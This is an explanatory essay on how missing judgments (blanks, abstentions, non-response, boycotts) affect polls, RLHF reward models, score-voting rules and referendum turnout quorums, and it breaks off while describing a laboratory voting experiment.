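# Abstention, silence and uneven coverage when human value judgments are combined

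## What can be missing, and how a combining rule reads the gap

Elections, rating sites and AI companies all combine many people's value judgments into one result. An election turns ballots into a winner, a rating site turns stars into a ranking, and an AI company turns people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a model that scores new answers. Some judgments are missing in nearly all such cases, and the rule that combines the rest has to handle the gaps somehow.

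The judgments can be arranged in a table with one row per person and one column per item. A missing judgment is an empty cell, whatever the reason for it. Coverage is the number of filled cells for an item, a pair of items or a group of people. Empty cells can far outnumber filled ones. In two sets of Yahoo music ratings described in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), more than 95% of the cells are empty.

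### Five kinds of gap

A response can be blank for several reasons. The person may never have been asked, because the survey firm drew other names or the website never showed them the item. They may have seen the question and skipped it, which is an abstention. Some people reply that they have no opinion. Others compare two options and find neither better. This is a tie, a judgment that carries information, but many datasets have no code for it and store it as a blank or drop it. Some people also stay away to weaken the result or deny it legitimacy.

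Records often put different reasons for a missing answer into one category. In a New York Times/Siena College poll of mid-2024, 41% of registered voters chose Joe Biden, 49% chose Donald Trump, and the remaining 10% were put in a single category for "Don't know" and refusals. Pollsters commonly discard that category when they compute two-party shares. Dominitz and Manski (2024) show in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that this raises Trump's share from 49% to 54.4%.

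Chat logs contain even less information. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers users who sometimes copy a chatbot's answer. The log records a copy only if the user likes the answer and is inclined to copy it, so a missing copy can mean that the user disliked the answer, wasn't inclined to copy it, or both. Users copy good factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, so a missing copy is better evidence of dislike after a factual answer than after casual conversation.

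Boycotts are the hardest to identify because the data look the same whether a voter boycotted the poll or was out when the phone rang. After the 2020 US election, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, raised the possibility that Trump's attacks on "fake" polls had turned answering a survey into a political act, and that his strongest supporters had refused to take part. The Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024) reports this along with a caution from Courtney Kennedy, a polling expert at Pew Research Center, that the effect would be hard to study.

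### What common rules do with a blank

Suppose ten people score two proposals from 0 to 5. All ten give proposal A a 3. Four give proposal B a 5, and the other six leave it blank. A wins on the sum, 30 to 20, but B wins on the mean, 5 to 3. Each rule makes an untested assumption about the six blanks. Summing in effect counts each one as a 0, while averaging counts it as a 5, the mean of the scores B received. If the six had scored B, it would have won under both rules as long as their scores averaged more than about 1.7.

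Requiring everyone to pick A or B instead would hide the problem. The four supporters would pick B, and the other six would have to guess. If those six split evenly, the record would show seven votes to three for B, with no sign that six of the ten answers were guesses.

Formal voting rules differ in the same way, sometimes within one institution. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from 27 member states vote on laws, most decisions need a qualified majority of at least 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under this rule an abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Sensitive matters such as foreign policy require unanimity, but an abstention does not prevent a decision, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*. So if 14 states vote in favour and 13 abstain, the proposal fails under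 a qualified majority but can pass under unanimity. A state that has opted out of a policy area, such as the euro, takes no part in the vote. The thresholds then apply only to the participating states, so the absent state is left out of the denominator, much as a blank is left out of a mean.

### Three statistical types of missing data

Whether a blank does harm depends on why it is there. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that produced the gaps, and statisticians still use three categories from that work. Van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, illustrates them with a weighing scale.

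Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of being blank. A weighing scale with a flat battery produces gaps of this type, and so does a random sample, in which the people left out differ from those included only by chance. Such gaps make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing is equal only within groups the analyst can observe. For example, a weighing scale may fail more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, but the analyst can correct for this if the surface is known. The name is misleading because the gaps can be very uneven, as long as recorded information accounts for the unevenness.

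Data are missing not at random when the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst accounts for everything recorded. This happens, for example, when a scale fails more often under heavy objects. Van Buuren's example from opinion research is that people with weaker opinions respond less often.

### Reweighting by group, and its limit

The usual remedy for uneven response is to weight each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the answers. A small example shows when this works. If 800 of 1,000 people belong to group M, where 70% approve of a policy, and the other 200 belong to group N, where 20% approve, true approval is 60%.

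Suppose half of group M answers the survey but only a tenth of group N, and that within each group approvers and disapprovers are equally likely to answer. The raw figure is 284 approvals out of 420 answers, or 67.6%, because M is over-represented. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

Now suppose that approvers answer twice as often as disapprovers (50% against 25% in M, and 10% against 5% in N). Approvers are then overrepresented among the respondents in each group, and reweighting gives about 73%.

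| | Equal response within groups | Approvers answer twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| Group M: approve / disapprove | 280 / 120 | 280 / 60 |
| Group N: approve / disapprove | 4 / 16 | 4 / 8 |
| Raw approval | 67.6% | 80.7% |
| Approval after reweighting | 60% | 72.5% |
| True approval | 60% | 60% |

The error cannot be detected from the right-hand column. The same 280, 60, 4 and 8 answers would also come from a population in which 82.4% of M and 33.3% of N approve, and in which 42.5% of M and 6% of N answer regardless of their views. For that population, the reweighted 72.5% would be correct. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any model in which gaps depend on the missing values has an "at random" counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. The original model splits into a part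 about the observed data and a part about the missing data given the observed. An analyst can build the counterpart by replacing only the second part with its "at random" version, so the two models differ only in what they imply about the missing values.

The evidence has to come from outside the table, for example from assigning items at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study that did this with users of Yahoo's internet radio service, who could rate songs from one to five stars as they listened. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, and the researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants had earlier chosen to give. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. In a survey, 64.85% of users said that their opinion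 of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about.

The data mix two kinds of gap. Listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, so many disliked songs never reached them, and they skipped some of the songs that did. Marlin and colleagues accept that the difference in ratings is not conclusive by itself, and base their argument on the ratings and the survey together.

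Elections provide another outside check because the votes are eventually counted. The 2020 polls overstated Biden's lead, and the survey firm SSRS describes a common hypothesis that Trump supporters had responded less often, even within the demographic groups that pollsters use for weighting. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that late polls overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 percentage points in 2024, after 4.6 points in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. In Republican-leaning areas, the polls reached too few Republicans relative to Democrats from the same areas, which weighting by area cannot correct. Pollsters also misjudged turnout, so non-response was not the only source of error. The bias was below one point in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, so pollsters cannot simply subtract a fixed amount.

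A very slight link between opinion and response is enough to do damage. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 2024 survey of 60,000 US adults using an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and voting for Trump, f is the sample as a share of the voting population, and σ is the spread of the vote, about 0.5 in a close race. Across states ρ averaged roughly −0.0044. Even a correlation this small gives a large error in Texas, which had 4,222 respondents for 11.4 million votes, so the square root is about 52 and the error is about 11 points. A random sample of about 19 Texans would have been as accurate. Respondents who never voted account for part of this, and adjusting for turnout shrinks the average correlation to −0.0030. The survey's final weights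 remove most of the error, but they use the election result, which no pollster has beforehand.

Before the outcome is known, an analyst can weight on a trait much more closely related to the answer. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* describes such a change, and adds that the benefit may not last as patterns of non-response evolve. An analyst can also report how much the result depends on assumptions about people who did not answer. In the right-hand column above, 284 people approved and 648 did not answer, so true approval could lie anywhere from 28.4% to 93.2%. Dominitz and Manski apply this reasoning to the Times/Siena poll, which had a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional result for Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about non-respondents, it becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that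 between 30% and 70% of non-respondents back Trump reduces the margin to 19.7 points.

The widest of these margins overstates how far off polls usually are. AAPOR found that late polls in 2024 missed the difference between the two parties by 3.3 points on average. Calculating that widest margin is still useful, because it shows that almost all of a poll's apparent precision comes from an assumption about people who did not answer.

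Reweighting can also make a result worse. In crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label images or texts, those who label most have the most influence. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, divided each label's weight by the estimated chance that the worker would supply it. On one dataset where prolific workers were less accurate, this raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 76.9% to 80.9% with two labels per task. In simulations where prolific workers were more accurate, the correction made the results worse. Telling the two situations apart requires the true labels, which the vote is meant to find.

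### How human comparisons train language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping how language models behave, also combines judgments from an incomplete table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on examples of good answers. Annotators then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

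The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores. The basic formula has no term for a tie or an abstention. The fit uses only comparisons that somebody made, so the reward model's scores for any other pair are predictions.

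The formula also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. Where they do not, fitting a single reward model to their choices already combines their preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) criticise this method as opaque in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They argue that developers should decide openly whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the answers.

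### Volume and intensity

Volume is how many people judged an item, and intensity is how strongly they feel about it. A sum combines the two, so a hundred people who give one point each count the same as twenty who give five. A mean keeps the average strength but discards the number of people. A count of pairwise votes keeps the number of people but discards the strength of their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that such a count doesn't show whether a voter strongly prefers one option or is "merely breaking a tie".

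The Bradley-Terry model recovers how strongly people prefer an answer only under favourable conditions. If one person compared the same two answers many times and chose the first 73% of the time, that would indicate a modest preference. The same 73% from many people may mean that everyone slightly prefers the first answer, or that 73% strongly prefer it and 27% strongly prefer the other. An even split can mean that the two answers are equally good or that annotators did not look closely enough to see the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison data alone cannot separate reward from attention and default habits.

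The radio listeners rated songs they loved or hated far more readily than songs that left them indifferent, so the number of ratings a song receives partly reflects how strongly people feel about it. A designer who wants the number of ratings to matter without adding up raw scores can set a hard quorum, which excludes items with fewer than a minimum number of judgments, or a soft quorum, which adds a fixed number of imaginary low or neutral ratings to every item.

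## Blank scores on a rating ballot

In score voting, also called range voting, each voter rates the candidates on a fixed numerical scale, and the candidate with the best overall score wins. The candidate with the highest total also has the highest average if every voter scores every candidate, but may not if voters can leave some candidates blank.

The method's best-known advocate, the mathematician Warren D. Smith, has changed his position on this. Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, defined the method as a plain sum of numbers between −1 and 1, but he later came to favour averaging only the scores that voters give. Much of the argument about the alternatives took place in an online discussion group of the Center for Election Science, an American voting-reform organisation, in a thread that began with Shentrup (2015), *Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system*, and ran into 2016.

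### The rules and one example

Suppose 100 voters score three candidates from 0 to 10. Five voters score A, and each gives it a 10. Sixty score B, with an average of 8, and all 100 score C, with an average of 7. In the table, S is a candidate's total, n is the number of voters who scored the candidate, and V is the number of voters.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
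| Sum | S | 50 | 480 | 700 | C |
| Average | S/n | 10 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Hard quorum of 50 scores | S/n, if n ≥ 50 | out | 8 | 7 | B |
| Smith's half-total rule | S/n, if S is at least half the highest S | out | 8 | 7 | B |
| Soft quorum, 10 ghost zeros | S/(n + 10) | 3.33 | 6.86 | 6.36 | B |
| Soft quorum, 40 ghost zeros | S/(n + 40) | 1.11 | 4.80 | 5.00 | C |
| Sanders's fill-in rule | (S/V) × (2 − n/V) | 0.98 | 6.72 | 7.00 | C |

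As in the earlier example of two proposals, the 40 blank scores for B count as 0s under the sum and as 8s under the average. If those 40 voters had all scored B, it would have beaten C as long as their scores averaged more than 5.5.

The hard quorum and Smith's rule both average the scores that voters gave, but Smith's rule sets the qualifying threshold in points, not in number of scores. *Why the "quorum rule"* explains that the rule is meant to stop a small group from electing someone almost nobody else has heard of. In the example the highest total is 700, so a candidate needs half of that, 350 points, to qualify.

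The general formula for a soft quorum is (S + C)/(n + K), where K is the number of ghost ratings and C is their point total. With ghost zeros, C is 0. A blank again drops out of the calculation, but the ghost ratings pull down a candidate with few real scores much more than one with many.

Eric Sanders, a participant in the thread, proposed filling each blank with the candidate's average multiplied by the share of voters who scored the candidate. For a given average, the fewer voters who scored the candidate, the closer the filled score is to zero. B averaged 8 from 60% of voters, so B's blanks become 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. A averaged 10 from 5% of voters, so A's blanks become 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

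### Setting the threshold

Smith's rule went through several versions, and *Why the 'half' cutoff in rule d?* gives the reasons. The first version required scores from at least 50% of voters. Suppose three camps that detest one another support X, Y and Z, with 26%, 26% and 48% of the vote. The supporters of X and Y can agree to leave Z blank. Only 48% of voters then score Z, so Z is disqualified, and X and Y each have an even chance. Neither camp gains by breaking the agreement. (Opponents of a referendum can use a similar tactic by staying at home if the law sets a turnout quorum.)

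A quorum of 33% defeats two camps but not three, so Smith lowered it to 25%, measured against the candidate with the most scores. Another reformer, Abd ul-Rahman Lomax, pointed out a different weakness. If 26% of voters wrote in someone not on the ballot and gave that person the top score, the write-in would have a perfect average, because the other voters, most of whom would have given a zero, would not think to score that person. The write-in could therefore beat a listed candidate whom everyone had scored at 90% of the maximum. The half-total rule prevents this, because the write-in has 26% of the possible points and needs 45%. It also prevents the earlier conspiracy, because Z still qualifies easily when only Z's supporters score Z, and has a perfect average.

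The soft quorum has no sharp cutoff of this kind, but somebody has to choose the number of ghost ratings. In the example, A wins with at most one ghost zero, B with 2 to 27, and C with 28 or more. The value of the ghost ratings also matters. If they are neutral 5s instead of zeros, C needs more than 300 to win. Andy Jennings, who analysed most of these rules in Shentrup's thread, liked the soft quorum but complained that it depends on "a tunable parameter that can completely change the winner".

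Smith imagined letting the candidates choose the number of ghost zeros, with each proposing a figure and the median taking effect. Little-known candidates would propose none, and famous ones would propose as many as possible. With two major candidates and three or more minor ones, the median would be zero, so the method would be the plain average. With two major candidates and at most one minor one, the median would grow without limit and the result would approach the plain sum.

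A formal argument supports soft quorums for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2011), in *How to Count Thumb-Ups and Thumb-Downs*, prove that only Dirichlet prior smoothing and its special cases satisfy two axioms borrowed from economics. This method is a soft quorum because it adds fixed amounts of imaginary positive and negative ratings to every item. The proof does not determine those amounts, so the designer still has to choose them.

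### The Wilson lower bound

Websites face the same problem when they rank items by user ratings. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, rejects two common solutions. Subtracting negative ratings from positive ones puts an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings above one with 600 and 400, although the second has a higher share of positive ratings. Ranking by that share puts an item with two positive ratings and no negative ones above one with 100 positive and one negative.

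Miller's alternative is to rank items by a cautious estimate of their approval rate. If p is the share of positive ratings among n ratings, the score is the lower end of a confidence interval that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927:

lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z sets the confidence level, and 1.96 is the usual value for 95%. The item with two positive ratings scores 0.34, and the item with 100 positive and one negative scores 0.95. When every rating is positive, the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), the same score as a soft quorum with about 3.84 ghost zeros. According to Miller, sites such as Reddit, Yelp and Digg have adopted the method.

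The formula is meant for yes-or-no ratings. Applying it to the three candidates anyway, with each average divided by 10 and used as p, gives A 0.57, B 0.68 and C 0.60, so B wins. Miller's *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* gives a different formula for star ratings. It adds one imaginary rating at each level of the scale and then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so it combines a soft quorum with a lower bound.

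Jennings and Smith both objected to using the Wilson formula in elections. The formula treats ratings as independent draws, like coin tosses, but a candidate's supporters may organise. It adjusts for chance error in a small sample but not for a sample made up mostly of fans, so a thousand ratings from fans produce a high score with a narrow interval.

Miller also notes that a blank can be informative, because many people who find something mediocre do not bother to rate it. A site could therefore divide positive ratings by the number of people who viewed the item. A blank then counts against the item only if the person viewed it. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* suggests refining this for forum posts by estimating, from screen size and scrolling, whether a user read the post.

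### When an extra ballot backfires

Jennings compared the rules on five criteria. The best known is participation, which requires that if A is winning, adding a ballot that scores A above B never makes B the winner. The sum meets this criterion because each score adds the same number of points however others vote.

When candidates are ranked by average score, casting a ballot can make a voter's preferred candidate lose. Suppose one voter has given A an 8, and 99 voters have given B an average of 7. A new voter who prefers A gives A a 5 and B a 4. A's average falls to 6.5, while B's falls only to 6.97, because one low score changes an average more when there are few other scores. B now wins, and the new voter would have done better to abstain.

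Under a hard quorum, even the strongest possible vote for A can make A lose. Suppose candidates need 50 scores to qualify. B has 49 scores averaging 9, and A has 99 averaging 7, so only A qualifies and wins. A new voter then gives A a 10 and B a 0. The zero is B's fiftieth score, so B qualifies with an average of 8.82 and beats A, who has 7.03. If the voter had left B blank, A would have won.

Jennings listed protection against this extreme case as a separate, weaker criterion. Smith's half-total rule meets it on a scale that starts at 0, because a zero adds nothing to B's total and so cannot help B pass the threshold. An earlier version of the rule that counted scores instead of points lacked this protection.

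Sanders's rule fails the full criterion in a less obvious way. In Jennings's example, one of ten voters gives A a 10 and the rest leave A blank, while B receives two 10s and eight zeros. With the blanks filled in, B leads A by 20 points to 19. An eleventh voter then gives A a 5 and B a 6. The 5 also raises the value of A's nine blanks, so A now leads B by 27.3 points to 26. Sanders first denied that the rule failed, but conceded minutes later. He then argued that the criterion was irrelevant, since a new voter ought to change the value of other people's blanks.

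The first of the three remaining criteria is that a small group of enthusiasts should not be able to elect someone unknown to everyone else. The second is that voters who know little about a candidate should be able to leave the judgment to those who know more. The third is that the formula should contain no arbitrary number that someone could adjust to favour a candidate.

| Rule | Participation | Strongest vote never backfires | No unknown winners | Voters can defer | No arbitrary constant |
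|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Average | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hard quorum | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Half-total rule | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Soft quorum | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wilson lower bound | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sanders's rule | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Sanders's rule and the sum each fail only one criterion, but Jennings ranked Sanders's rule below the soft quorum for simplicity. The failures also differ in severity. Smith calculated that if the number of ghost zeros is a tenth of the number of voters, a vote cannot backfire when the voter's scores for the two candidates differ by at least 91% of the scale. He thought much smaller differences would be safe in all but contrived elections.

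The sum is the only rule that meets the participation criterion, and it is also the only one that prevents voters from deferring. Smith thought no rule could both meet the criterion and let voters defer, though the thread contains no proof. The conflict is easiest to see with an average. A voter who defers accepts the other voters' verdict, so a blank has to count as roughly the score the candidate already has. If that score is 8, giving the candidate a 5 is worse for the candidate than leaving a blank, even when the voter likes every rival less.

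### Jennings and Smith on what to give up

Jennings would keep the participation criterion and use the sum. Few voting methods satisfy the criterion, and he regarded satisfying it as one of score voting's great advantages. He also said he had never seen a convincing case for deference. His own attempts to construct one did not work, because a candidate with an average of 10 from 55% of voters also beats one with an average of 5 from everybody under the sum, by 5.5 points per voter to 5. Candidates B and C in the example above are a better test. C wins under the sum only because the 40 people who left B blank are treated as if they would have scored B far below the 60 who did score B.

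Smith would give up participation. In *Blanks (Xs)*, on his website, he argues by analogy with dice. Someone who rolls 5,000 dice but can see only 1,000, because the rest are under the couch, should estimate the total from the visible ones and not count the hidden ones as zeros. In the thread he added that if even 20% of voters score a candidate, their average is a highly reliable measure of the candidate's perceived worth.

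The analogy works only if the dice under the couch resemble the others. Jennings replied that the people who score a candidate may belong mostly to one party, in which case their average is a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. In the terms of the previous section, Smith's estimate is unbiased if scores are missing completely at random, and Jennings suspected that they are missing not at random. The Yahoo radio listeners rated songs they loved more readily than songs they disliked, which supports that suspicion. Smith accepted that people who know a candidate may be unusually favourable, but thought that another habit of voters more than offset this.

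That habit is to give unknown candidates a zero to be safe. During the 2004 US election, Smith ran an exit poll in which people scored seven candidates. They gave nearly three zeros per ballot, and over 70% more zeros than blanks. Smith concluded that a large election needs no quorum. In the example, if just two of the 95 voters who left A blank had given A a zero to be safe, A's average would have dropped to 7.14 and B would have won.

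The poll figures are weaker evidence than Smith suggests because they count all zeros together, and some of those must have come from voters who knew a candidate well and disliked them. A quorum is meant to back up voters' habit of giving unknown candidates zeros, but it could also weaken that habit. *Why the "quorum rule"* predicts that voters who no longer fear an unknown winner will leave more blanks, and welcomes this as more honest.

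Write-in candidates are the clearest exception to Smith's argument, as Jennings pointed out, because voters cannot give a protective zero to someone whose name is not on the ballot. Smith agreed that he would want a quorum if an election allowed both listed and write-in candidates. Jennings also raised the possibility of letting each voter set a default score for every write-in they had not scored. Rating websites have much the same problem, since users cannot mark down an item they have never come across.

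Whether a sum treats blanks cautiously also depends on what the scores measure. A sum counts a blank as zero, which is optimistic when high scores mean harm. Smith gave the example of a vote to find the worst food. Very few people have eaten a deadly mushroom, so its total score for badness could be lower than that of a hamburger that everyone knows and mildly dislikes.

### What voters mean by a blank

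STAR Voting, a method in which the two candidates with the highest total scores go to an automatic runoff, counts blanks as zeros. Its advocates say that averaging only the scores given would unfairly favour little-known candidates with a few strong supporters. They add that officials could still publish the number of blanks separately.

The Fedora Project, which develops a version of the Linux operating system, also chose to sum the scores. Its voting tool required a number for every candidate. In the support ticket *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*, the user jorton objected that any voting system must let people abstain. The reply was that Fedora had deliberately adopted a version of range voting from a list on Smith's website. That list describes the version as biased against lesser-known candidates.

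*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that tested how much the treatment of blanks matters with real voters. It had 2,340 participants at five polling stations during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. The ballots stated that a blank would count as 0. This was the lowest grade in Saint-Étienne, where the scale was 0, 1, 2, and the middle grade in Louvigny, where it was −1, 0, 1.

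The researchers weighted the samples to match the national vote and added one point to the Louvigny grades to align the two scales. The average grade was 0.56 in Saint-Étienne and 0.82 in Louvigny. François Hollande came first on both scales, but the last-placed candidate, Jacques Cheminade, went from 13% of Hollande's score in Saint-Étienne to 45% in Louvigny. Marine Le Pen, whom many voters strongly rejected, dropped from fifth place to eighth, behind three minor candidates.

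The treatment of blanks explains only part of the difference. Minor candidates also received the top grade more often in Louvigny, which no default score for blanks can explain. The records do not distinguish a blank from a deliberate 0, so Baujard and colleagues could not measure the two effects separately.

In a second experiment, during the 2017 election, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon removed the ambiguity by counting a blank as the lowest grade on every scale and telling voters so (*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, 2020). In Strasbourg they also assigned the scales at random, so differences between towns could not affect the comparison. Minor candidates still did better when the scale included a negative grade. For example, after the three-grade scales were again adjusted to line up, Cheminade's average was 0.14 without a negative grade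 and 0.37 with one. Many voters who did not support these candidates were evidently willing to give them the lowest grade when it was called 0, but not when it was called −1.

A substantial number of voters also adapted to the rule about blanks by never ticking the lowest grade, since an empty line counted the same. When the researchers recalculated the results with blanks as the middle grade, Le Pen's score rose dramatically, although few voters were indifferent to her and most of her blanks were rejections. Averaging only the filled-in grades would have discarded those rejections as if they were abstentions.

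*Blanks (Xs)* proposes a ballot that would distinguish having no opinion from leaving a row blank. Each row has a "no opinion" option next to the numbers, and the voter circles one entry.

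## Turnout quorums in referendums and in Facebook's user votes

In a referendum on a single question, most of the missing judgments belong to people who do not vote. A simple majority rule ignores them, so a small number of voters can decide the matter for everyone. Many countries therefore add a quorum, set as a share of the whole electorate. The quorums in the previous section applied to a single candidate's scores.

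*Referendums in Europe*, an analysis of the legal rules in European states, distinguishes two kinds of quorum. Under a participation quorum, a vote is valid only if a set share of registered voters, typically half, takes part. Under an approval quorum, a set share of the whole electorate, commonly between 25% and 40%, must vote for the proposal, and the yes votes must also outnumber the no votes. If a vote misses its quorum, the law normally stays as it was.

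*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) lists three reasons for requiring a quorum. A low turnout may make the result look illegitimate. An active minority may win a vote that it would have lost if everyone had taken part. Some decisions, such as those about sovereignty, may need broader agreement than a bare majority. After the 2016 Brexit referendum, which had no quorum, a widely circulated petition demanded a second vote with a participation quorum of 75%.

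### How a no vote can help the yes side

Suppose there are 100 electors and a participation quorum of 50%. If 35 vote yes and 20 vote no, turnout is 55%, so the vote is valid and the proposal passes. If the 20 opponents stay at home, turnout is only 35%, so the vote is void and the proposal fails. Only six of them need to stay at home, because turnout would then be 49%.

This is a no-show paradox, in which people get a better result by not voting. Rating ballots can have the same fault, which violates the participation criterion. *The voter who wasn't there* (Côrte-Real and Pereira, 2022) found that quorums introduce the paradox even into a choice between two options.

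Under a 50% participation quorum, if every opponent stays at home, supporters have to make up half of the electorate by themselves. A full boycott therefore turns the participation quorum into a 50% approval quorum, which is stricter than most approval quorums in use.

A partial boycott can backfire. Suppose the quorum is 50 voters, and 45 electors support a proposal while 55 oppose it. The proposal would fail if everyone voted, but if only five opponents vote, turnout is exactly 50 and it passes by 45 to 5. A participation quorum can therefore let through a change that most people oppose, as well as block one that most people want. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, prove that both errors can occur when voters act rationally. An opponent's vote can hurt their own side by completing the quorum, or help it by cancelling a one-vote lead for the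 reform. In their model the first is more likely, even when people expect turnout to reach the quorum.

An approval quorum of 30% removes this motive because only yes votes count towards the threshold, so a no vote can never help the proposal. With 35 yes votes, the proposal passes whether or not the 20 opponents vote. Maniquet and Morelli show that under this rule, the only rational choice for anyone who cares about the result is to vote for the side they prefer.

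But their model leaves out the effort of voting. If opponents expect only 25 yes votes, they can stay home because the proposal will fail anyway. An approval quorum can therefore lower turnout among opponents even though a no vote never helps the proposal pass. In Weimar Germany, the constitution required a majority of eligible voters as well as of votes cast. Proposals to confiscate royal property in 1926 and to repudiate war guilt in 1929 won 93.3% and 94.5% of the votes, but both failed. Most opponents had evidently not voted.

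### Why parties may stop campaigning

Many people vote only if a campaign persuades them to. In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) therefore model two parties, one for a reform and one for the status quo. Each party decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to the polls. Neither knows what share of the public supports the reform, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

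In the main example, winning is worth 4 units to each party, and a party that spends x units gets a share 1 − e^(−x) of its supporters to vote. The table shows what happens when each party makes its best choice given the other's.

| Participation quorum | Spending against reform | Spending for reform | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
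| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, expected turnout is 50%. With a quorum of 40%, the party defending the status quo stops spending and expected turnout falls to 35%. Turnout would have exceeded 40% if there had been no quorum, which Herrera and Mattozzi call the quorum paradox.

With a 25% quorum, the status quo party again spends nothing, but the reform party gets about 62% of its supporters to vote. That is enough to reach the quorum whenever at least 41% of the public supports the reform, so the reform can pass with minority support. Herrera and Mattozzi advise setting the quorum below half of the target turnout to avoid this paradox.

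Under an approval quorum, a party that pays for its campaign can also save money by betting that the other side will fall short. According to Maniquet and Morelli, Herrera and Mattozzi found no substantial difference between the two kinds of quorum because they focused on party mobilisation. How much an approval quorum discourages voting therefore depends partly on whether people decide for themselves to vote or wait for a party to mobilise them.

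Herrera and Mattozzi also report figures from Oregon, which in 1997 introduced a 50% participation quorum for local measures on property tax. Of 1,117 measures, 141 failed because of the quorum, and four-fifths of those had a turnout above 40%. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to reach the quorum, even if all of them had voted no. In those cases, staying home did more to stop the tax than voting no would have. The figures do not measure how many people stayed home for that purpose.

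### Turnout and boycotts in European referendums

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, compared all referendums held from 1970 to 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union. Abstention was more than ten percentage points higher in referendums with a participation quorum. They found no such effect for approval quorums. Countries choose their own rules, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

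Stockwell and Atikcan (2026), in *On the determinants of referendum boycotts in Europe*, studied parties' calls for their supporters to boycott referendums. They collected 223 national referendums in 37 countries since 1972, leaving out Switzerland because it holds so many. They searched the news for boycott calls, accepted only those that two independent sources confirmed, and found 61 referendums with a boycott. Boycotts were more likely where there was a quorum, where democracy was weaker and where the question concerned sovereignty.

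The study counts participation and approval quorums as one category, so it cannot show whether approval quorums avoid the problem. It does show that groups call for boycotts for many different reasons. Keeping turnout below a quorum was the boycotters' main argument in only 13 of the 61 cases. One was Romania's 2018 referendum against same-sex marriage, where human rights groups hoped that turnout would stay below the required 30%. Opposition parties in authoritarian states more often said that voting would lend legitimacy to the government. In the Brexit referendum, which had no quorum, a small socialist party called for a boycott because it rejected both options.

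A quorum does not always lead to boycotts. Stockwell and Atikcan found none in Portugal, which has a 50% participation quorum. Portugal's referendums on legalising abortion in 1998 and 2007 still failed for lack of turnout.

### Quorums in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the quorum while keeping everything else the same. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recruited 216 students at the University of Heidelberg and put them in groups of nine for 48 rounds of voting. In each round, they randomly assigned every student to the side of change or the side of the status quo. The students knew the odds of being on each side but not which side the others in their group were on.

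Each student stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer then drew a random cost in that range, and the student voted if the cost was no higher than that amount. Everyone on the winning side earned 425 points. Voters received another 25 points whatever the result, to represent the satisfaction of doing a civic duty.

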